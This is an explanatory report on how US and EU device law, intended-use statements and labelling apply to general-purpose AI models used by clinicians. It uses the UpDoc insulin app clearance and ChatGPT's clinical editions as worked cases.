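# Intended-use statements and competence limits for general-purpose AI models in clinical care

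## How general-purpose models reach clinicians, and who sets their limits

A general-purpose AI model is one that its developer built for many tasks rather than a single medical function. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Clinicians use these models to draft letters, summarise records, search the medical literature and work through possible diagnoses. Medical-device law requires the maker of a device to state in writing what the product is for, which patients it suits and when not to use it. Developers of general-purpose models publish other documents: usage policies, contract terms, and model cards, which describe a model's uses, tests and limitations. They write these mostly for customers in all industries. A competence limit is the point past which a system stops handling cases well enough, whether or not anyone has written it down.

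To announce its hospital products, OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, published a picture of a screen on which a neurologist has asked about a patient with cognitive decline after a stroke. The reply includes a table of possible diagnoses, with likelihoods and cited sources. Before acting on it, the neurologist might reasonably want to know whether anyone responsible has stated that the model is fit for this use. For an authorised device, the neurologist would check the labelling, which is all the written or displayed information that comes with the product, including instructions. For a general-purpose model, the documents to check depend on how the model reached the screen, even if its answer would be the same.

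### Three routes to the clinic

The simplest route is for the clinician to open a general assistant, usually ChatGPT, in a browser, on the same terms as any member of the public. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,004 general practitioners (GPs) in the United Kingdom in January 2026. Of the 522 who used generative AI (models that produce text or images) in their clinical work, 67% used ChatGPT.

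Employers often add no written guidance of their own. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous wave of the same survey, run a year earlier. In that wave, 85% of respondents said their employer had not encouraged them to use the tools, 3% reported a ban, and 95% had no professional training in them. Where a practice has no policy, the provider's general terms may be the only written limits that come with the assistant.

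Some providers also offer editions for clinical work. ChatGPT for Clinicians, which Ophthalmology Times covered at its launch in April 2026, is free to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States who verify their licence. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, lists "reasoning through differentials" (weighing possible diagnoses against each other) among the common uses, so the provider is inviting the neurologist's question. OpenAI adds that the product supports professional judgment without replacing it, and that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions.

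OpenAI provides the hospital edition, ChatGPT for Healthcare, to organisations, whose administrators control who has access. Since September it can also use the patient's chart. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a link to Epic, a widely used electronic record system, that lets a clinician ask what has changed since the patient's last visit.

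Much of the paperwork for both editions concerns privacy. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a company that handles identifiable patient information for a hospital or clinician signs a business associate agreement. An eligible individual can sign one for the clinician edition, while the organisation signs for the hospital edition. The agreement covers how patient data may be handled but not the quality of the table of diagnoses, so a clinician can't judge a tool's clinical fitness from the label "HIPAA-compliant".

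The remaining way clinicians reach a model is through another company's product. OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets outside software send text to a model and get text back. Abridge, which OpenAI names as a customer, uses the API for a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician deals with Abridge and can use the tool without seeing OpenAI's terms.

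### How many clinicians use them

In the UK survey, 52% of GPs used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 25% in 2025 and 20% in 2024. Letters were the most common task (51% of users), but 28% of users used the tools for differential diagnosis and 27% for treatment options. About one in seven of all respondents therefore used them for differential diagnosis. Among users, 47% of locums, who move between practices, did so, compared with 21% of partners. Blease and colleagues recruited a convenience sample from a single professional network and warn that it may over-represent digitally engaged doctors. All three waves used the same recruitment method, so the steep rise is probably more reliable than the exact level.

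American figures are higher, but they cover AI of every kind and so don't show how many physicians use general-purpose models. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked physicians in January and February about 17 uses of AI, and 72% had at least one in their practice. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, and summaries of research and standards of care were at 39%. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered, although its summary presents the total as current use.

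The largest count is for a specialised tool, OpenEvidence, a question-answering platform for clinicians. It had 703,265 monthly active users in June 2026, and about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic's essay on the study, *When the answer will be there* (2026), notes that three of the study's authors work for the company. It also reports that the share of questions about fields other than the clinician's own ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties, and was highest in emergency medicine. With any tool of this kind, clinicians are least likely to notice a poor answer when they ask about a field outside their own.

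### Who writes which document

Four parties help bring a model into a patient's care. The provider develops the general-purpose model and offers it to others. The manufacturer is legally responsible for a medical device, including one that runs on another company's model. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that puts a system into use, and the clinician types the question and acts on the reply.

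| Party | Writes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Usage policy, contract terms, model card | Customers' agreement to its terms |
| Manufacturer | Labelling, including instructions for use | The provider's terms, and whatever the provider discloses about the model |
| Deployer | Local policy, training, conditions of access | Contracts, and labelling if the product is a device |
| Clinician | The query and the entry in the patient's record | Any of the above that someone passes on |

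One party can hold several of these roles. A neurologist in private practice who signs up individually for ChatGPT for Clinicians is both the user and the deployer, with no committee or local policy in between.

Often no manufacturer has set limits on a model's clinical use, because a company that builds on a provider's model becomes a manufacturer only if its product is a medical device. That depends largely on the product's intended use, which in US law means its general purpose, judged from the objective intent of those responsible for its labelling. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies keeping to administrative work until the rules are clearer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, has authorised more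 than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, after the agency published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026, that none of them used generative AI. An American neurologist will therefore find no FDA-authorised labelling for a generative model.

Even a willing manufacturer may not know how a model works or what went into it if the model belongs to someone else. In the August paper, the FDA suggested that a provider could voluntarily file confidential information about its model with the agency, which would consult the file when it assessed a device that runs on the model. Brigid Bondoc, another lawyer in the MedTech Dive article, compared this to the maker of a gel capsule, who would rather show the recipe to the regulator than to the drug company. The idea has no force yet, as the FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the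 Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as a basis for discussion and neither draft nor final guidance.

Deployers can also write their own limits, as Duke University Health System in North Carolina has done. Its innovation institute built Scout, a tool that runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions about a single patient's record, with a citation for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Duke's security office spent the first months of 2026 checking whether patient data could leak and whether users could coax harmful content out of the model. The compliance office and a committee on algorithm-based decision support then gave their confirmation. In July the hospital opened Scout to 8,306 accounts.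 Each user had to first take a course of about 11 minutes, and also had to acknowledge an agreement that the hospital would log their use.

The neurologist's question about post-stroke decline is out of scope in Scout but allowed in ChatGPT for Clinicians, although both use OpenAI models. OpenAI limits its product by the user's profession rather than by task, as Duke does with Scout.

### Open inputs and fixed inputs

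Device law developed around products with a narrower range of behaviour than general-purpose models. For example, a program that reads electrocardiograms accepts only recordings of a set length from a set arrangement of electrodes, and returns one heart rhythm from a fixed list. Its maker can collect recordings of every rhythm on the list, run them through the program and report how often the result was right. The program may still be unsafe for some patients whose recordings fit the format. It will return a result for a child, for instance, even if the maker tested it only on adults. But a recording can fall outside the tested range in only a limited number of ways, and the maker can list most of them in the instructions.

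A large language model processes text as short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply is complete. The input can be any text, such as a discharge letter, a question about a newborn's dose or a case history with the key finding left out. The computation does not check the request against a list of permitted patients or conditions. Providers train models to decline some requests and put filters around the models, but without these measures the process would produce a reply to any input. Because the software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random, the same question can get different replies.

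The FDA draws much the same contrast. DHInsights, a digital-health publication, quotes the agency's view that methods for evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. In its discussion paper, the FDA adds that generative AI products may rely on models that change rapidly and often. Because testing every possible input is impossible, the agency is considering an approach closer to how doctors are assessed, with examinations first and supervision afterwards. Open-ended inputs also make the written limits less clear. MedTech Dive notes in an earlier report on the paper that it can be harder to know where a generative device's intended use ends.

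### Four limits

Four different limits are therefore in play when a clinician puts a case to a general-purpose model:

- The legal scope of a device is the use, condition and patient group for which its manufacturer may market it.
- The contractual scope is what the provider's terms allow a customer to do with the model.
- The tested range is the set of tasks, patients and settings in which someone has measured how a particular version performs.
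- The competence boundary is the line between the cases a system handles to a set standard and those it does not, whatever its documents say.

No device labelling sets a legal scope for the neurologist using ChatGPT for Clinicians, and OpenAI lists this kind of question among the product's uses. The range of uses it has been tested for is harder to determine. Before the January launch, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians review over 600,000 model outputs in 30 areas of focus. It also reported scores on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical scenarios for which physicians wrote the marking criteria, and cautioned that the scores are not percentages of correct answers. In September, OpenAI reported that physicians had rated 99.1% of responses safe for the link to patient records, across 27 uses and 4,363 ratings. The four uses it names are pre-visit review, clinical timelines, medication review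 and handoff summaries. All four involve organising a chart, so good results on them are weak evidence of how well the product ranks the causes of cognitive decline.

Test results also apply to a specific version of the model. The January announcement concerned GPT-5.2, but by April, according to Ophthalmology Times, OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-5.4 in the clinician edition. A neurologist who read the first scores and kept using ChatGPT through the spring could have been relying on a version those scores did not cover.

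The limits of a model's competence are even less certain. Clinicians regularly use both general and specialised models, but Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, found few independent evaluations of whether either kind improves patients' outcomes. Most of what the neurologist can read about the model's performance comes from the company that makes it.

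## Intended use, indications and labelling in United States device law

FDA judges a medical device against its maker's statement of what the device is for, and clinicians receive that statement as part of the labelling.

### Intended use and indications for use

Intended use in US law depends on objective intent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), evidence of that intent can include labelling, advertising, what the company's representatives say or write, the product's design, and how it is distributed. If a firm labels its software "for education only" while its sales staff tell hospitals that it detects strokes, those claims are also evidence of intended use. A firm's knowledge that clinicians use its authorised device for something else does not, by itself, establish a new intended use.

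A product can also gain a new intended use after it goes on sale. A distributor or seller who offers it for a use the supplier did not intend must provide adequate labelling for that use.

Indications for use are more specific. They name the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for, so two devices can share an intended use and have different indications. FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), a guidance document that the agency still lists as final, gives the example of a laboratory test for antibodies to *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. The existing test was for patients with known or suspected ulcers, and the new indication was for children with known or suspected ulcers. The intended use was the same because FDA had no evidence that the risks would be substantially different in children, and a good deal was already known about the test at different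 ages.

A narrower indication sometimes creates a new intended use. FDA had cleared ultrasound machines for examining soft tissue in general, but it would not treat helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions as part of that use, because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. The narrower indication changed the decision that would depend on the image, even though the physics of the scan may be identical.

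To compare indications, FDA ranks them by how specific they are. For a diagnostic device, the least specific indication is simply to measure something, such as heart rate. A more specific one names a group of patients or a part of the body. More specific again is a clinical purpose such as screening, and at the far end is a claim about results, for instance that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. Each step narrows the wording, but the later steps promise more. FDA's decisions in the guidance include these:

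| General use already on the market | Proposed specific use | Same intended use? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding *H. pylori* in ulcer patients | Finding it in children with ulcers | Yes |
| Ultrasound of soft tissue | Distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves | Yes |
| Catheter access to blood vessels | Catheter access to the vessels of the nervous system | Yes |
| Ultrasound of soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | No |
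| Measuring a clotting factor in people who may lack it | Predicting stroke in people without symptoms | No |
| Destroying soft tissue in urology | Treating prostate cancer | No |

The agency declined to set a fixed rule for separating the two groups. Its reviewers consider whether the specific use brings new risks, how much it affects public health, how well the medical community understands it, and whether the general use's measures of success still apply. They also consider whether the device is a tool or the treatment itself. For example, surgeons used suction devices to clear tissue and fluid during operations, but in liposuction, removing tissue is the purpose of the operation. FDA decided that liposuction was a new intended use and required a full approval application.

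For the same reason, how broad a description of an AI product sounds may be a poor guide to how much it claims. "Answers clinicians' questions" covers many uses but claims little about any of them. "Ranks the likely causes of cognitive decline after a stroke" is much narrower, but it is a diagnostic claim about particular patients that someone would have to show was true.

### Directions, warnings and contraindications

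Labelling also has to tell people how to use the device. *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the basic standard that a layperson could follow the directions and use the device safely for its intended purposes. Directions may be inadequate if they leave out a use that the company advertises or that is common in practice. They may also be inadequate on quantity, frequency, duration, timing in relation to meals or symptoms, method, or preparation. The regulation predates modern software, and much of this list fits a medicine or an appliance better than a program. Preparation is an exception, since software often depends on someone entering the right data in the right form.

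Many devices are unsafe for laypeople to use, whatever the instructions, and their labelling has to meet a different standard. FDA (2025) explains in a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that the labelling of a prescription device must be adequate for a practitioner licensed by law to use it. The maker can assume medical training but must still supply the information that training does not, such as which patients the device suits and how it behaves.

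Labelling also covers contraindications, warnings and precautions. A contraindication is a situation in which nobody should use the device because the risk outweighs the benefit. A warning or precaution tells the user about a hazard without ruling out the use. FDA took its approach to these headings from the rules for prescription drugs. It explained in its *Device Labeling Guidance* that a lack of definitions had caused disputes between applicants and reviewers, which had needlessly lengthened reviews.

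A contraindication gives a clinician more information than a gap in the indications does. If the indications cover only adults, a paediatrician knows that the manufacturer makes no claim about children, but not whether that is because the device would harm them or because the company never tested it on them. A contraindication for children would make clear that harm is the reason.

Some limitations are too mild for any of these headings but still worth knowing. FDA's draft guidance gives the example of a model whose training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. This limitation may not justify a warning, but a clinician would want to know about it when the model's output suggests the rare form.

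### What depends on the statement

Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for administering a health facility, supporting a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping electronic records, and moving or displaying certain data. It has also excluded clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, if that software meets further conditions. A program that summarizes text could therefore fall outside device law when a hospital uses it to prepare bills, but within it when the maker offers it to detect disease. These exclusions are harder to apply to general-purpose models.

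If the product is a device, its purpose also affects its class. Class I is for low risk, class II for moderate risk and class III for high risk. Most AI-enabled devices so far are in class II, and most reached the market through a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after the section of the law. In a 510(k), the company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, the predicate. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance.

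A company therefore has a strong reason to word its intended-use statement to match a predicate. If FDA finds that the intended use is new, the device goes into class III by default. The company must then either develop clinical evidence and seek premarket approval or, if the device is of low or moderate risk, ask FDA to place it in a lower class through a De Novo request. FDA accepts that an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

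The intended-use statement determines what the company has to test. FDA's quality rules define validation as objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements for "a specific intended use". OpenAI's HealthBench scores could form part of a validation, but only after someone had specified the product's intended use and the performance required.

The intended-use statement still matters after a device is sold, because a company generally needs a new 510(k) if it significantly modifies the device's design or intended use. This requirement is awkward for AI devices, which their makers expect to keep changing. Congress responded in 2022 by letting companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future modifications and how the company will check each one. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another review.

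### The UpDoc clearance, field by field

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. It is a useful case because its intended-use statement is narrow even though patients can talk to the app. A small California company, also called UpDoc, submitted it in September 2025. The FDA cleared it on December 23 under the number K253281 and published its reasoning in the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* (FDA, 2025).

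The indications cover people aged 18 or over who have been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. They exclude a 16-year-old with the disease and an adult whose doctor suspects diabetes but has not yet diagnosed it. The product's function is "medication management", a broad term that the next sentence of the indications narrows to instructions about insulin that follow a healthcare provider's plan.

That plan contains most of the medical judgment. A trained provider uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rule for adjusting the dose and the response to non-emergency high or low glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken in a phone app, by typing, speaking or connecting a glucose meter. UpDoc's software then works out the next instruction from the provider's settings.

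UpDoc is available by prescription only, so a patient can't just download it and start adjusting insulin. Under special conditions for use, FDA says it should not be used in patients with type 1 diabetes. This could be inferred from the indications, which mention only type 2, but the explicit statement helps a clinician choosing a tool in a hurry, since people with either disease may take the same insulins.

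UpDoc also has a fixed list of supported drugs, made up of 14 insulin products that include long-acting, short-acting and premixed types. If a patient takes something else, the provider has no setting for it. General assistants have no such list, so a clinician can ask ChatGPT about any insulin, including one that reached the market after the model's training ended.

Some of the limits are built into the software rather than written in the labelling. According to the company's summary, which FDA published with its letter, the software changes a dose by no more than 20% in either direction unless the provider sets another limit. If a patient repeatedly needs a lower dose, the software prompts the provider to review the case. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention.

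This lock is an early, simple form of what might be called a scope notice, a message during use that the present case is outside the product's limits. The lock is possible because the plan lists specific symptoms, and anything not on the list triggers it. Matching the patient's words to the list is difficult. A patient who says "I've been a bit off since lunch" may or may not be reporting a symptom of low blood sugar, and the software has to classify the remark before it can apply the rule.

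The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin calculator from the company Hygieia. UpDoc's summary shows the two products' indications side by side, and the wording differs. The d-Nav text covers calculating the next dose of insulin, while UpDoc's begins with medication management and mentions voice and text. UpDoc argued that the intended use was still the same because both products determine the next insulin dose from a provider's prescription. FDA agreed, and its own comparison lists both intended use and indications as "Same". Both products are in class II, under a regulation whose title refers to lung-function calculators. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, notes in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that this old category now includes several kinds of dose calculator.

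UpDoc needed only fairly light evidence because it had a close predicate. The company wrote that it did no clinical testing for the submission. It tested the software and its cybersecurity, and ran human-factors studies, which examine whether people can operate a product without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians who manage diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes whose experience with technology varied. FDA concluded that they could use the device safely. The published documents don't give the number of participants or their error rates.

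Human-factors studies can't show whether patients' glucose control improves. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford University, published in 2023. But the clearance did not rely on that trial, and FDA's summary does not show how UpDoc itself affects patients.

The last field is the change plan. FDA's summary refers to six categories of change but lists five, the same number as in the company's document. UpDoc may adjust default settings, such as the target range for fasting glucose, and may add new insulins. It may also add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, improve or translate the screens, and accept data from new sources. Some of the listed changes are substantial, such as raising the maximum dose that a provider can set.

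Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and must not alter the core clinical decisions. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and no unit-conversion errors are permitted. Users learn of changes through the app, the portal and updated labelling. UpDoc needs a new 510(k) if it departs from the plan in a way that makes a major change to the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Failing to submit one would make the device adulterated and misbranded in law.

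The published categories cover new voice commands and new languages but do not mention replacing the software that talks to the patient. Such a replacement might or might not fit one of these categories, and the company says it will assess any change outside the plan to see whether it needs another submission. This would be a practical concern for a product that relied on another company's language model, since the provider might retire that model on its own schedule.

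### Is UpDoc a generative AI device?

On June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced what it called the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform for real-time patient care. According to the consultancy Innolitics, UpDoc said the product uses patient-facing large language models. Innolitics called it the first cleared device of its kind in a headline, but wrote in the article that it could not tell whether the announcement concerned the December clearance or a newer one that FDA had not yet published.

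FDA's documents describe a cloud application with two components, a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a "Clinical Service". They do not identify the technology behind either component or use the term "language model". Press coverage from 2024, which Innolitics cites, reported that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The cleared product could plausibly contain one, but this coverage is not evidence about the version that FDA reviewed more than a year later.

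Other sources suggest otherwise. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way, which matches the government's count of zero. The reporter knew about UpDoc's product, since the same article quotes the company's chief executive and says it uses "agentic AI" to follow up with patients.

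These accounts could be consistent. FDA may count a device as generative only if a generative model produces its medical output, and in UpDoc the dose comes from fixed rules. The model would then be a way of entering data, somewhat like a keypad. Or the language models could belong to a later version, or to features outside the cleared function. The public record doesn't settle the matter, so it would be unwise to cite UpDoc as proof that FDA has accepted a language model in patient care, or the agency's count of zero as proof that no cleared product contains one.

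Innolitics favours the first explanation and concludes that companies seeking a 510(k) should limit the model to conversation and leave the clinical decision to conventional, testable code. This is a sensible way to contain the risk that the model will invent a dose, but it could still mishear or misfile what the patient said. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the software records 150, the code will compute the wrong instruction. FDA's summary has no figures on how often the conversation service records patients' words correctly, which may be the missing information most useful to a clinician.

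### What labelling for AI devices should contain

FDA has proposed that manufacturers give clinicians much more information of this sort. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, mainly covers what companies should submit before they sell an AI-enabled device. It also recommends that labelling state plainly that the device uses AI, explain how the AI serves the intended use, and describe the model's inputs, performance and limitations.

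FDA wants the labelling to describe the model's input data and any steps the user must carry out to prepare them. If the data come from another machine, the manufacturer should list the compatible models of that machine and their settings. If a missing input can stop the device from producing a result, the labelling should explain the effect. FDA also suggests defining even ordinary terms such as "sex", because a hospital may record a patient's sex as registered at birth while the manufacturer's data use the patient's own description.

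The performance information should let readers judge whether the test conditions resemble those in the clinic where the device will be used. FDA recommends describing where the test data came from, how many cases there were and how experts established the right answers. The results should include confidence intervals and be broken down by patient characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and by site and type of equipment. A device that is accurate overall can still work badly for one group. The manufacturer should give similar details about the data it used to develop the model.

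FDA recommends that the labelling describe all known limitations, including those too mild for a warning. It also suggests that manufacturers could include a model card, but does not propose to make this compulsory. Unlike a provider's model card, this one would appear alongside the indications and would have to be consistent with them.

These recommendations suit a device with a fixed task, such as the electrocardiogram program. A company that built a diagnostic assistant on a general-purpose model would find them harder to follow. It could describe the input as text, but a neurologist would still not know which facts the text must include to get a good answer. The quality of its list of known limitations would also depend on how thoroughly it had looked for them.

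None of the new recommendations is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is recommended, and FDA has marked this document as a draft that is not for implementation. Manufacturers must still provide adequate directions for use, and FDA presents clear information about the model as one way to do so. A company can use the draft to judge what reviewers are likely to look for, but a clinician can't assume that the labelling of an AI device already on sale follows it.

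FDA has been slow to finalise the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its device centre's plan for the year to September 2026, put the draft on the second-priority list, for documents that the centre publishes if it has the resources. The plan also listed new guidance on general and specific intended uses, the subject of the 1998 document, and on "Substantial Equivalence with Limitations" for 510(k) devices, both under construction and without a date.

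FDA has since given the AI draft higher priority. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on October 2 that the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months included finishing that draft and producing a first draft of guidance on generative AI. FDA took comments on these priorities until November 30.

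## Intended purpose and instructions for use in European law

European law also starts from the maker's statement of what a product is for, which it calls the intended purpose. Two regulations use the term. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers devices from bandages to software. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems and general-purpose models, but most of its duties for AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

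### How a manufacturer fixes the purpose

Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines a device's intended purpose as the use the manufacturer gives in the data it supplies, including the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material, and the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence). Claims in a sales brochure therefore help define the intended purpose, just as the manual does. The American test of objective intent is wider because it also covers the product's design and distribution.

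The intended purpose determines whether software is a device at all. Under recital 19, software is a device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Software for general purposes is not a device, even in a healthcare setting. A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation but is not binding. A word processor, for example, does not become a medical device when a surgeon uses it to write up an operation. The distinction is less comfortable to apply to a general assistant that can rank the causes of a patient's cognitive decline, but the recital's test is what the manufacturer intends, not what the software can do. A neurologist who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank those causes is probably using software that has no intended purpose in the device sense, and so no instructions for use or contraindications.

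A company other than the model's developer can build a medical device on a general-purpose model. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, describe Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million downloads by June 2024. Its "AI Doctor" chat function runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, offers personas such as a cardiologist, and suggests diagnoses and treatment plans. They conclude that the app qualifies as a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose. In November 2024 they searched app stores and the web for health applications built on language models, and none of those they identified had approval as a device in the EU or the United States. Their list is a selection, so it can't show how common unapproved products are.

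*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to products aimed at patients. A model is likely to be device software if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. A model that offers general health information may fall outside device law, but data-protection and consumer rules can still apply.

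Article 7 bans misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance. A company may not claim functions the device lacks, create a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or fail to disclose a likely risk. It also may not suggest uses beyond the purpose covered by the device's conformity assessment, the check that it meets the regulation. For example, a company with a certificate for a tool that detects lung cancer could not advertise the tool with a screenshot of it diagnosing dementia. The ban covers only devices, so an inflated claim about a general assistant falls under consumer and advertising law, unless the claim itself gives the assistant a medical purpose.

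Article 16 places the manufacturer's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. A reseller that offered the lung-cancer tool for tuberculosis screening would have to manage the risks of that use and produce the clinical evidence for it.

Article 16 only concerns products that are already devices. A company that builds a diagnostic app on a general-purpose model is the manufacturer of a new device, because the model was never a device whose purpose the company could change. The model's provider stays outside device law as long as its own statements don't give the model a medical purpose.

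Article 5(5) exempts hospitals that build tools for their own patients from most of the regulation, on several conditions. One is that the hospital must justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs at the right level of performance. The tool must still meet the safety requirements in Annex I. A European hospital that wanted something like Duke's Scout, but with diagnosis included, might consider this exemption.

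### What the instructions must contain

Section 23 of Annex I sets out what the manufacturer has to tell users. The instructions must give the intended purpose and clearly specify the indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users. They must also cover:

- the clinical benefits to expect and the device's performance characteristics
- residual risks, which are those that remain after the manufacturer has reduced them, and any side effects
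- any special training or qualifications that the user needs
- warnings, precautions and limitations of use
- for software, the minimum hardware and security measures it needs to run as intended.

A manufacturer that has to tell users about a residual risk must present it as a limitation, contraindication, precaution or warning. If the manufacturer has a website, it must also publish this information there and keep it up to date. Devices in the two lowest risk classes, I and IIa, don't need instructions if people can use them safely without any, but a manufacturer would struggle to show this for software that suggests diagnoses.

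The section requires performance characteristics but does not prescribe how to report them. For instance, it does not require separate results by age, sex or severity of disease, which FDA's draft guidance calls for. Two manufacturers could both comply while giving very different amounts of detail, and a neurologist might not learn how many of the test patients had had a stroke.

### Safe design before warnings

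Section 4 of Annex I ranks the ways a manufacturer may control a risk. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture. For risks that it can't eliminate, it then adds protective measures where appropriate, including alarms if necessary. Last, it provides safety information (warnings, precautions and contraindications) and, where appropriate, training for users.

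Suppose a manufacturer has tested a diagnostic tool only on adults. As a design measure, the software could check the date of birth in the record and block the diagnosis if the patient is a child. If hospitals sometimes had good reason to go ahead, the tool could instead interrupt with an alert when the patient was under 18. Or the manufacturer could write "for adults only" in the instructions and rely on the clinician to follow them. This last option costs the manufacturer the least money, but it works only if the clinician reads the instructions, remembers them and notices that the patient is a child.

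The UpDoc insulin app would fit this ranking quite well, although it went through the American system. Its cap on dose changes is part of the design, and the lock that follows an unlisted symptom is a protective measure. The statement that the app is not for people with type 1 diabetes is safety information. On-screen messages can be harder to classify. A message triggered by something in the present case works like an alarm, while a banner on every screen regardless of the patient is closer to a printed warning.

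The regulation therefore ranks a limit that exists only in a document below other forms of control. Such a limit can be lawful, for example where the software cannot detect the situation. But if a simple age check would have worked, a manufacturer that relied on a sentence in the manual would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. Under the annex, however, a manufacturer need not reduce a risk in a way that worsens the balance of benefit and risk. An age check could worsen that balance if it blocked many adults because their records lacked a birth date.

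The AI Doctor app shows that a written disclaimer may achieve little on its own. The app displays one when a user first opens it, stating that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. In one of three scripted tests by Freyer and colleagues, the user reported shortness of breath, chest pain, anxiety and nausea after a long-haul flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. These symptoms can indicate a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that can kill within hours. The two physicians who assessed the replies judged that the user needed immediate medical attention. Three tests are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that the disclaimer had no effect on the advice, which is why the regulation requires manufacturers to work on the design first.

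These rules do not bind the provider of a general assistant that is not a medical device, so the provider can lawfully state a limit on medical use in its terms without repeating it elsewhere.

### The AI Act's second layer

The AI Act calls the developer of an AI system or a model a "provider", so the manufacturer of an AI-based device is normally also a provider under the Act. Here, however, "manufacturer" and "provider" keep their earlier meanings.

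AI is "high-risk" under Article 6 if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. Device law assigns this assessment to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess manufacturers' products. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or above, and all devices in those classes need assessment by a notified body. Most diagnostic tools built on language models would therefore be high-risk.

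Article 3 of the AI Act defines intended purpose much as device law does, but adds the specific context and conditions of use and includes technical documentation among the places where a company states them. It also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, such as a tired registrar using an adults-only tool on a 16-year-old. The Medical Device Regulation does not define such misuse, but it also requires manufacturers to assess the risks, so they must consider predictable uses even if the stated purpose excludes them.

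Article 9 of the Act ranks risk controls in the same order as Annex I of the device regulation. Article 13 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy to which the company has tested and validated it, with the metrics. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could reduce that accuracy or create risks to health. Where appropriate, they must report performance for particular groups of people and specify what input data the system needs. For a clinician deciding whether a tool suits a certain patient, this may be more useful than the general reference to performance in device law.

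Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the deployer to put in place.

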